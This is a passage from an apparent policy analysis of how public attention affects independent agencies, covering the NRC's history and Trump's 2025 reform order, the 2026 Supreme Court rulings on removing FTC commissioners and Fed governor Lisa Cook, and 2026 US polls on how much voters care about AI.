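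Public criticism was only one reason for the split. After the 1973 oil embargo, the government also wanted to combine its scattered energy research, and the AEC had laboratories to build on. Most of the commission's staff and tasks continued under new names, as happened in many of the closures that Lewis counted. Even so, legislators protected the AEC for two decades and stopped after its work became visible and contested, which is the order of events that the strong claim predicts.

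### Why the NRC survived Three Mile Island

An accident can quickly make an agency's subject salient, but only if people hear about it. In 1966 part of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor melted, but no radiation was released. The event became famous largely through *We Almost Lost Detroit*, a book published nine years later. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, the national press covered it daily, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave. After the accident, a majority of people polled opposed new plants for the first time.

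President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report criticised the NRC for putting licensing ahead of safety and found that some senior offices still had the AEC's promotional attitude. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, which would have ended the NRC's main legal protection. Carter kept the five-member body but replaced its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, and in 1980 strengthened the chair's powers. Of the four ways an agency can fail, only the last occurred, and in a mild form, since Hendrie stayed on as a commissioner.

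The earlier separation of regulation from promotion helped protect the NRC. In 1974, critics of the AEC could propose the obvious remedy of taking away one of its two jobs. Congress had already done that by 1979, so critics could no longer say that the regulator was also responsible for promoting reactors. Kemeny's findings show that the separation was less complete in practice than on paper, but politicians who wanted to punish the NRC had no equally simple reform to propose.

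The lack of an easy replacement for the NRC explains less. About 70 reactors were running, and somebody had to inspect them every day. The Department of Energy was a poor choice to take over because it promoted nuclear power, and any new regulator would have needed the same engineers. These were good reasons not to close the NRC, but they don't explain why it kept its commissioners and their legal protection, since a single administrator could have used the same staff.

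The NRC probably survived mainly because people who were angry with it wanted more regulation, which it could supply itself. It issued no new operating licences until February 1980, tightened the requirements on plant operators and stationed inspectors permanently at every plant. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. A minister could win favour by paying for a cancer drug that NICE had refused, but no minister or president could win favour by overturning a safety rule just after an accident. Voters' demand for stricter regulation was enough for the NRC to survive despite its poor reputation, which Carpenter's theory does not explain well.

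Utilities bore much of the burden. The first reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania got its operating licence six years after its construction permit. The second, under construction at the time of the accident, took thirteen. Operators complained in a 1981 survey that constant new orders and paperwork distracted them from running plants safely. Lichter observed in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* that hearings had multiplied and grown sharper in tone as public opinion turned. But the industry also needed a regulator the public would believe, and the NRC and the Department of Energy both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

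### The threat of 1998

Industry complaints led to what people in the industry call the NRC's "near-death experience," nineteen years after Three Mile Island. In 1994 several utilities paid the consulting firm Towers Perrin to study the NRC. The study found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not going along with NRC requests. The study was hardly neutral, since regulated companies commissioned it, but the NRC's own inspector general also found in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on what mattered for safety.

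At a Senate hearing in July 1998, the president of the industry's trade association described nearly twenty years of failed reform. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. The NRC suspended its oversight programme and in 2000 replaced it with one that grades problems by their importance to safety. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, praised the result.

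The new programme may well have been better regulation, so it would be unfair to call the change simply industry capture. But the threat fits poorly with the strong claim, because the NRC had gained rules and inspectors after an accident that dominated the news, but a subcommittee hearing that few voters can have noticed put a third of its budget at risk.

Later laws continued in the same direction with support from both parties. A law that took effect in 2019 required the NRC to develop a licensing process suited to new kinds of reactor. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act required it to add to its mission statement that regulation should not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. The NRC accordingly adopted a new mission statement in January 2025 that includes "enabling" nuclear technology. This made the separation between regulation and promotion that Congress established in 1974 less clear,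 although the NRC was not promoting the industry as the AEC had done.

### The order of May 2025

Donald Trump then went much further than Congress had. In his executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" to guard against remote risks. He set a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. He also ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, decide on any new reactor within 18 months of an application, and cut staff outside areas such as new licensing. A team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, was to take part.

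In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), without citing any of the legal grounds for removal. A year later the Supreme Court removed the need for such grounds at independent agencies in general. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, report critics' fears that presidents could use the ruling against the NRC. A separate order had already made the NRC's rules subject to White House review, so the NRC can no longer show draft rules to the public before formally proposing them.

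In July 2026 the NRC published a 553-page licensing proposal, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. The table compares four of the order's instructions with the rules the NRC had proposed or completed by November 2026.

| Subject | Order of May 2025 | The NRC's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has tested | Review only the risks that are new in commercial use | Final: applicants may use the test data but must still meet NRC requirements |
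| Radiation | Reconsider the model in which any dose may do harm, and the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposed: keep the model and the basic dose limits, but replace the duty with graded steps |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Cut it to the legal minimum and focus its licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues | Final: focus reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies |
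| Public hearings | Streamline them | Final: about a year for most contested cases and six months for the simplest |

The change in the first row could have let applicants bypass the NRC, which would have had little left to decide about those designs if another department's approval had settled most safety questions. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must also identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety, and the NRC will still make its own assessment. On radiation, the NRC's proposal retains the model, which lacks a sound scientific basis according to the order. But the NRC wants to drop a duty that McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, describes as a foundation of radiation safety for 50 years. In both cases, the NRC seems to have moved in the direction it was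 told to while keeping some judgement of its own.

The rule on the advisory committee, whose warning about Fermi 1 the AEC had hidden, follows the president's wording more closely (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Many specialists wanted the committee to spend less time on familiar designs, and Longstreth and colleagues recommend this change. The new hearing schedule also has a basis in the ADVANCE Act, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). It is therefore hard to say how much of this the NRC would have done anyway. But an agency that rewrites its rules to a president's timetable, with his officials reviewing the drafts, has lost some independence even if the rules are good.

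### Who wanted faster licensing

Public attention explains little of this. The order did not follow an accident or a popular campaign against the NRC. Its stated reasons are energy supply, jobs, competition with other countries and power for industries such as AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) lists lower regulatory barriers and support for the domestic nuclear industry among the aims. The rule on reactors that other departments have tested drew only 136 separate comments, although it affects how new designs reach the market.

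Investors and developers had a great deal at stake. Venture capital investment in new nuclear companies reached a record in 2025, and owners of data centres wanted more electricity quickly. When the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy in June 2026, he cited soaring power needs as the reason for regulators to act faster (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Voters care about energy too, so the push had some connection to public concerns, but people can want more electricity without wanting a weaker nuclear regulator.

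The industry did not agree on everything. Its trade association supported dropping the "as low as reasonably achievable" duty for new reactors but keeping it for existing plants. Longstreth and colleagues, who want many more reactors, warn that too much change at once could slow licensing and damage public trust. They also report that the NRC was already getting faster. It finished reviewing the construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Some of the pressure seems to have come from the president's wish to control independent agencies in general, since the order on White House review also covered other agencies.

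The extra reward *g* in the earlier inequality describes this situation better than voters' anger does. With the same numbers as before (*s* = 0.1, *v* = 10 and *g* = 3), a president gains 4 points by attacking but loses 6 while for-cause protection is in force. If the president expects the courts to allow dismissals, the loss may fall to 2, which makes attacking worthwhile even though hardly anyone is following the issue.

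Opponents have been trying to draw more public attention. In July 2026 Democrats in Congress objected to a bill that would limit independent reviews of reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). In September two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to Nieh about the combined effect of changes to 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They asked for any formal dissents by NRC staff and asked under what circumstances the NRC would restore a rule it had dropped (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

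An accident would do more than any letter to draw public attention back to the NRC's work. Longstreth and colleagues point out that a start-up facing bankruptcy has reason to take larger risks with a demonstration reactor, and that even a minor incident could set the whole industry back. In 1979 the NRC could respond to public alarm by becoming stricter on its own authority, but after another accident the White House would have to clear any new rules.

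## The Federal Reserve and the Supreme Court rulings of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended for-cause protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably at dozens of similar agencies, in the ruling that exposed nuclear regulators to dismissal. On the same day, however, it upheld that protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank. The Fed's decisions affect what most households and businesses pay to borrow, so it should be in more danger than almost any other agency if politicians attack whatever is visible and costly.

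### What the Fed decides

The law requires the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate that influences what lenders charge their customers. If a rise in that rate pushes the interest on a $300,000 loan from 5% to 7%, the borrower pays $21,000 a year in interest instead of $15,000 and has $6,000 less to spend on other things. Businesses also borrow less and put off building and hiring. Weaker spending makes it harder for sellers to raise prices, but it also puts some people out of work. A cut in the rate has the opposite effects.

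Few voters can judge whether a particular interest rate rise is the right size, so the decision is technical. It is also distributive, because borrowers and people who lose their jobs bear most of the cost of keeping prices stable for everyone.

Politicians have a reason to want lower interest rates than the Fed does. Former Treasury secretaries made this argument in a brief that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson quoted in her concurrence in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Stable prices and steady growth require a long and often unpopular commitment, while politicians gain from pleasing their constituents now. A president facing a November election benefits from a spring rate cut if the new jobs arrive before the higher prices do.

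Congress designed the Fed to resist political pressure. The president nominates its seven governors and the Senate confirms them, but they serve staggered 14-year terms and the president may dismiss them only "for cause". The Fed sets its own budget without asking Congress. The governors hold seven of the twelve votes on the committee that sets interest rates, and representatives of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, which commercial banks own, hold the other five.

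The Federal Reserve Board has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. A president therefore fills two seats in a four-year term, plus any that governors leave early. A president who could dismiss governors at will could, with the Senate's agreement, replace all seven and control a majority of the votes on interest rates.

### Two national banks that did not last

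The United States had and lost national banks before it created the Fed, and Chief Justice John Roberts recounted their history in the majority opinion in *Cook*. The Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. It then gave the job of maintaining a sound currency to a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, had the same kind of independence. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed it, thought that even a suspicion of political control would ruin its credit.

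Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, regretted it during the financial instability that followed the War of 1812, and chartered a Second Bank in 1816. The president appointed only 5 of its 25 directors. President Andrew Jackson hated the Second Bank, and in 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter. He wrote in his veto message that he would not make the rich richer at the expense of farmers, mechanics and labourers. He easily won re-election, and the bank came to an end.

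Jackson's veto fits the strong claim closely. He told voters that an institution few people understood was taking from them to enrich others, and he gained at the polls. The attack was also easy, because the charter would lapse unless a new law extended it, and Jackson only had to refuse to sign one. The default rule had protected each list of base closures, but here it worked against the agency. A president who wanted to end the Fed's legal protection today would need Congress to pass a law.

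The country then went almost eighty years without a central bank and suffered financial panics in 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907. The 1907 panic began when speculators failed to corner the copper market, and it brought down about 2,000 firms and 130 banks. Congress created the Fed in 1913. Roberts blames the panics in large part on Jackson's campaign. If so, voters and politicians learned the harm of abolishing a central bank only after it was gone.

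Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented in *Cook*, disputes that the Fed belongs to this tradition. He argues that the early banks mainly provided banking services to the government and did not officially set monetary policy. He writes that the Fed's designers looked instead to Europe, especially to Germany's Reichsbank. In 1910 Senator Nelson Aldrich worked out a plan for a central bank with representatives of three large New York banks, and he swore everyone present to secrecy. President Woodrow Wilson accepted much of the plan but insisted on adding a government agency to control the system, which became the Fed's board. Aldrich presumably expected a public outcry over a plan that bankers had helped to write, so even the creation of the Fed depended partly on keeping voters from noticing the bankers' role.

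When Congress revised the Fed's structure in 1935, it considered whether the law should protect the governors from dismissal. Witnesses first advised legislators to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission that was due to be decided that year. After the Court ruled in the commission's favour, they told Congress that the decision gave ample legal grounds for protecting the governors too, and Congress added the protection. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in 2026, on the same day that it upheld the governors' protection.

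### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

In August 2025 Donald Trump became the first president to try to dismiss a Fed governor, the economist Lisa Cook. Joe Biden had appointed her to the board in 2022 and then to a full term ending in 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter on social media accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her principal residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that Cook must resign. On 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal.

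Cook's lawyers say she made an inadvertent error and that other documents described one of the homes as a vacation property. They also say that the president and a third of his cabinet reportedly did the same thing (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). Trump has repeatedly sought lower interest rates, so his critics suspected that the mortgages were a pretext.

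After returning to office in January 2025, Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials from independent commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In most of these cases, his administration argued that the protections were unconstitutional. He told Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. But he accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of misconduct, and his lawyers conceded in court that the law protecting governors was valid and that a policy disagreement would not be cause for dismissal.

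The Fed's protection already had some effect before the Court ruled on it, because the president had to find an accusation. But accusations are not hard to find, particularly when another agency can search an official's old mortgage papers. The protection was worth little unless someone other than the president could decide whether an accusation was sufficient.

Cook sued within days. A federal judge ordered on 9 September that she stay in office while the case went on, and an appeals court left the order in place. The Supreme Court heard arguments in January 2026 and did not rule until the end of June.

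### How most commissions lost their protection

*Humphrey's Executor* had supported insulated agencies for 91 years. In 1926, in a case about a postmaster in Oregon, the Supreme Court had held that a president could dismiss executive officials without the Senate's consent. Nine years later it ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt, who had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the reasons the law required. The Court regarded the commission's work as mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", closer to making rules and judging cases than to carrying out the president's duties. Congress took the ruling as permission to insulate other agencies. Within weeks, the House had added protection from dismissal to the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board, and dozens of other agencies received similar protection over the next decades.

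The Court began to doubt the precedent in the 1980s and narrowed it in several cases from 2010. Six justices overruled it in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces about 80 laws. It writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the government's name, and Roberts counted each of these as executive power.

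Part of Roberts's reasoning concerns blame. The framers chose a single president, he wrote, so that people would know whom to hold responsible for a harmful measure. If the argument from blame correctly explains why legislators create insulated agencies, Roberts was objecting to the agencies' whole purpose. He also doubted that such agencies escape politics. He quoted an earlier opinion that freedom from the president often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress, which is close to what Lewis assumed.

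Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had given these agencies great power only because the president could not direct them, and that the Court had now given him that power. The ruling also weakens forms of insulation that remain in law. For example, a president can satisfy a party-balancing rule by dismissing the other party's commissioners and leaving their seats empty. The Federal Trade Commission had two Republicans and three Democrats in January 2025. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, and Trump dismissed the other two Democrats in March, leaving none. Party-balancing rules seemed to lengthen agencies' lives in Lewis's data, but those agencies could usually count on keeping the members the rules required.

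Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service suggests it could require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission can act. On a five-member commission divided three to two, a four-vote requirement would give the minority party a veto. But if the president dismissed both minority members, the remaining three could not pass anything. Because such a requirement can only block action, it can stop a commission from carrying out a president's wishes but cannot make it act against them.

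The decision formally concerns one commission, but ABA Journal reports that roughly two dozen other agencies have similar protections. Sotomayor lists those likely to lose them, including the agencies that manage the country's energy supply, investigate chemical disasters and protect consumers from dangerous goods. Others handle complaints of discrimination at work, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). None of them has to close, but they have experienced or risk what this report calls removal of leaders and loss of independence.

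### What the Court required before a governor can go

The table compares the two cases.

| | *Trump v. Slaughter* | *Trump v. Cook* |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Federal Trade Commission: five commissioners, seven-year terms | Federal Reserve board: seven governors, 14-year terms |
| Grounds for dismissal in the law | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | "Cause", which the law does not define |
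| The president's stated reason | Her service did not fit his administration's priorities | Alleged false statements in mortgage applications |
| Vote | 6 to 3 for the president | 5 to 4 for the governor |
| Result | The president may dismiss commissioners at will | Dismissal requires cause, notice and a chance to respond, and courts can review it |

The majority in *Cook* rejected the government's argument that only the president could decide what counted as cause, because a protection that the president alone interprets would not restrict him. It also rejected both sides' definitions of cause. The government wanted the term to cover any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook wanted to limit it to poor performance in the job or ineligibility for it, which would have excluded anything she did before joining the Fed.

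The Court chose an intermediate standard but did not fully define it. It called for a "substantial threshold" that depends at least partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. Judges should ask whether the accusation shows that the governor is unfit or whether the president just wants a more congenial replacement. Roberts explained that this matters even for governors whom nobody has accused, because if any past misstep could get them removed, they would vote on interest rates knowing that.

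The majority ruled for Cook on a narrower point, holding that an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before the president decides. Cook was entitled to at least an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The government had claimed that she got all the notice she needed from a social media post in which Trump told her to resign and linked to a news article.

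According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), a full trial is unnecessary, and written submissions may be enough. The majority also confirmed that judges may keep a governor in office while a lawsuit continues. This matters because a governor who is out of office during a three-year lawsuit misses all the decisions made in that time, even if the governor eventually wins.

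The Court did not decide whether Trump may dismiss Cook. The record did not contain the mortgage documents, and the majority said that he was free to try again with proper procedure. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in dissent that this made little sense, because she read the lower court's order as barring him from dismissing Cook over the mortgages at all, however fair the hearing. She therefore thought the Court should not have left the order in force. The majority read the order as blocking only the August 2025 letter.

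The Fed's position is stronger than the 5 to 4 vote suggests. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026) calls the margin surprisingly thin, but the four dissenters had different reasons. Only Thomas argued that the Constitution forbids protecting the governors. Barrett thought the Court should not have reached that issue because the government had not raised it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wanted to decide only the two questions that the first judge had ruled on. In a case two years earlier, Alito had described the Fed as a special arrangement sanctioned by history. Five justices have therefore upheld the protection, one has rejected it, and three have not ruled on it.

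### The second attempt

The administration resumed its effort within weeks, as the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026) reported on 7 August. In September the Fed raised interest rates, although Trump had called for a cut. Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed chairman earlier in the year, led the decision, but Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider committee for forcing the increase.

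That rise is evidence that the Fed was still independent in practice. The chairman has only one of twelve votes, so choosing a new one had not given the president the interest rate he wanted. This also made the other seats, including Cook's, more valuable to him.

On 9 October, Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to examine the accusations against Cook, with a private hearing planned for 5 November at the White House and a public transcript to follow. This followed the outline of what the Court had required, but Cook's lawyers wondered whether it was "simply a box checking exercise", according to Rugaber's report. The hearing did not take place on that date. On 6 November the two sides asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). By 17 November Cook had declined to appear at a hearing planned for December,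 calling the process unfair and its outcome predetermined (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). Her lawyer said she had no legal obligation to attend (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*).

A hearing before a committee that the president created cannot do much to restrain him. The requirement that he state his evidence protects Cook, because a judge can then compare that evidence with the Court's threshold. The procedure has also given her time, and she was still in office almost fifteen months after the letter of dismissal. By contrast, the Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of her job while her case was pending.

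### Why the famous agency fared better

The strong claim correctly predicts an attack on the Fed but not its outcome. A president who disliked the Fed's decisions tried to remove one of the people who made them, but the Fed kept its protection while boards that few voters follow lost theirs. The votes help to narrow down the several possible reasons. Sotomayor, Jackson and Justice Elena Kagan would have protected both agencies, so the Fed's special position did not decide their votes. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases, so the different treatment of the Fed depended on what persuaded them.

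Both relied mainly on history for their legal argument. They argued that the Founders kept the early national banks out of the president's control, so the Constitution allows Congress to do the same for a modern central bank. Justices on both sides of the Court were not convinced that this history distinguishes the Fed from other agencies. Barrett asked how history could support both a rule that every official who exercises executive power must answer to the president and an exception to that rule. The Fed has many ordinary regulatory powers, including seeking civil penalties of up to $1 million a day. Sotomayor accepted that some work should be kept away from politics but saw no reason why only monetary policy qualified. The Regulatory Review calls Roberts's account of the early banks historically inaccurate.

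The history also gives Roberts less support than he needs. The Founders gave a bank independence, but one of the two banks expired when Congress lost interest, and a popular president destroyed the other. So even if their example supports the legality of an independent central bank, it gives little reason to expect one to survive.

Roberts and Kavanaugh both gave fear of economic damage as a second reason. Roberts did not want to "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions. Kavanaugh warned that even temporary uncertainty could cause turmoil in the American and world economies, and wrote that he would not risk it "just so that we can further mull over" a long-familiar issue. Economists had worried that partisan influence over the Fed could destabilise markets and lead to a recession, according to Courthouse News' *With Fed independence on the line, Supreme Court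 left no room*. Since *Cook* was decided by one vote, Kavanaugh's worry may have decided the case, although he said that history mattered most to the constitutional question.

Financial markets give the Federal Reserve an unusual defense. Investors who suspect that politicians will hold interest rates down before elections expect higher inflation, and they may demand more interest on long-term loans to compensate. They can react the same day, which makes it more expensive for the government to borrow. By contrast, if a president takes over the agency that checks toy safety by dismissing its leaders, the harm may take years to appear, and nobody may connect it with the dismissals.

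In the earlier inequality, this reaction adds to *c*, what a politician loses by attacking the agency. If an attack would gain a politician 5 points and lose them 2, but alarmed investors would add a further loss of 5, *c* rises to 7 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Investors watch the Fed whether or not voters do. They are an organised interest, like the industries in Stigler's theory, but their attention protects the agency.

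There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, Kavanaugh predicted turmoil but did not estimate how large it would be, and a warning that everyone repeats can influence judges even if it is exaggerated. Second, the prospect of turmoil did not stop Trump from trying to dismiss Cook. At most it affected how he tried, and the Court's own signals could explain that equally well. About a year before the rulings, the Court had described the Fed in an unsigned order as "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, so Trump's lawyers had good reason to avoid a constitutional challenge.

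The Fed also had defenders whom judges of both parties would take seriously. Former Treasury secretaries and other former officials filed briefs supporting Cook, and Justice Jackson relied on them to argue that economists of all persuasions agree on the value of an independent central bank. This fits Carpenter's theory of reputation well. Supporters of the other agencies also filed briefs, but they could not point to the same agreement among experts, or to a disaster on the scale of the panics that followed Andrew Jackson's veto.

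Visibility alone is a poor explanation, because the Second Bank was just as famous and did not survive. Its opponent could win votes by attacking it, and nobody could punish him for doing so. The Fed's fame probably helped indirectly. So many people depend on the Fed that many had thought about what would happen if it lost its independence, and some of them were in a position to tell the Court.

The rulings are an imperfect test of how salience affects an agency's survival. The justices applied a general rule about executive power and made one exception, rather than removing protection from each obscure agency because it was obscure, so the comparison has a single famous agency on one side. The justices also have lifetime appointments and did not have to consider what voters thought of interest rates or the Federal Trade Commission. Congress did not vote on either decision, although Roll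 Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026) describes the two as reshaping presidential control of the executive branch.

The decisions leave elected politicians with different powers over the two kinds of agency. Congress cannot pass a law restoring for-cause protection at the Federal Trade Commission, however popular it might be, because the Court has held that protection unconstitutional there. Congress can take back some of the commission's powers, but Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto such a bill, so it would need two-thirds of each chamber. But the Fed's protection remains an ordinary law that Congress may repeal. A president who had a majority in both chambers and persuaded voters that the Fed was to blame for their mortgage payments or lost jobs could end it.

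Congress has less freedom to extend the exception. In a footnote, the majority in *Cook* declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy. This discourages any plan to protect another regulator, such as one for AI, by placing it inside the Fed.

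## How much voters care about AI

Interest rates affect almost every household, which gives politicians a reason to fight the Federal Reserve. Under the strong claim, an agency regulating frontier AI would be in similar danger if voters cared as much about its decisions. Most of the large numbers in American polls from 2026 measure worry about AI or support for rules, not salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with others. Someone who fears AI and wants strict rules for it may still vote based on food prices.

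### Worry about AI and support for rules

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC) polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Two weeks later, 57% of adults in another national poll said AI was bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

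Polls find different levels of worry partly because their wording differs. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% of 1,202 adults interviewed from 24 to 27 September were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC News poll, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. But Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned. The other 38% were very concerned, which is close to the ABC News figure.

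Support for rules is even broader. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Because the question mentioned this tradeoff, it gives better evidence of support than a question about safety alone. The poll also found that 77% wanted companies either to slow down or to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

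It is harder to say whether opinion has changed. In June, 68% of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced models, according to 960 WELI's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). The 86% figure from September comes from a different question, so the two figures do not show a rise. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm changed little, and was 53% in September.

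Support for safety standards might weaken if voters thought the standards would make the US fall behind China, which is President Trump's main argument against slowing down. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the Quinnipiac results, reports that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but that it is unclear how people would rank this against safety. AP-NORC's results suggest that safety would come first, although neither poll made people choose between the two. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

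People may support a rule in general but dislike a particular decision made under it, as the British dispute over cancer drugs suggested. In the ABC News poll, 50% of adults said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. Some people who want strict regulation would therefore lose something if a regulator withheld a product they found useful.

### How much AI weighs in a vote

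Pollsters may measure how much people care about an issue by letting them choose any number of important issues, asking them to rate each issue separately, or asking them to name just one in their own words. The table gives results of each kind. The AP-NORC and Gallup figures come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The Economist/YouGov (2026) and Pew Research Center (2026) asked the open-ended questions.

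| Poll, all in 2026 | Who answered | What they answered | Result for AI | Another issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 1,119 adults | Which issues were among the most important for their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Registered voters | Whether an issue was extremely important to their vote for Congress | Building data centres, 30% | Iran, 47% |
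| The Economist/YouGov, 10–12 October | 1,403 registered voters | The country's most important problem, in their own words | No separate category | Inflation, 22% |
| Pew Research Center, 6–12 July | 2,779 registered voters | The one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, in their own words | Below 4% | Economic issues, 29% |

The form of the question explains most of the range. AP-NORC's figures for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so the average person counted more than three of those five issues among the most important. AI came last of the five. When people could name only one issue, almost no one named AI. In the Economist/YouGov poll, only 2% of answers fell outside the named categories, none of which was AI. The true share may be somewhat higher, since a person who fears losing a job to AI may have been counted under the economy.

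Open questions fit the definition of salience better because respondents have to choose between issues. But these questions miss issues that many voters rank second or third, which can still decide a vote if the candidates seem equally good on the economy. AI's weight in voters' choices is therefore probably higher than the open questions suggest and lower than the 35% in AP-NORC's poll.

That range spans the threshold in the earlier inequality, where politicians left an unpopular agency alone as long as salience, *s*, was below 0.2. No poll measures *s* directly, but an equally unpopular AI regulator would be in danger if *s* were close to AP-NORC's 35%, and safe if it were close to the results of the open questions.

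The polls agree much more about which issues come first. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy ranked first in Pew's October survey. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked ahead of other issues in Gallup's results. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) covers another AP-NORC result, in which about eight in ten registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and roughly seven in ten said the same about ending the war. If the war ends or prices settle, AI could become more salient even if no one cares more about it.

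Culpepper argued that politicians respond to how much attention they think voters are paying to an issue, and congressional staff thought AI mattered little to voters this spring. In April, senior staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Of these staff, 93% chose inflation and 6% chose AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. Their view may have changed since, as the survey preceded the summer's security incidents and most of the campaign. Voters could also come to care much more about AI, as they did about Europe in Britain.

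### AI in the midterm campaign

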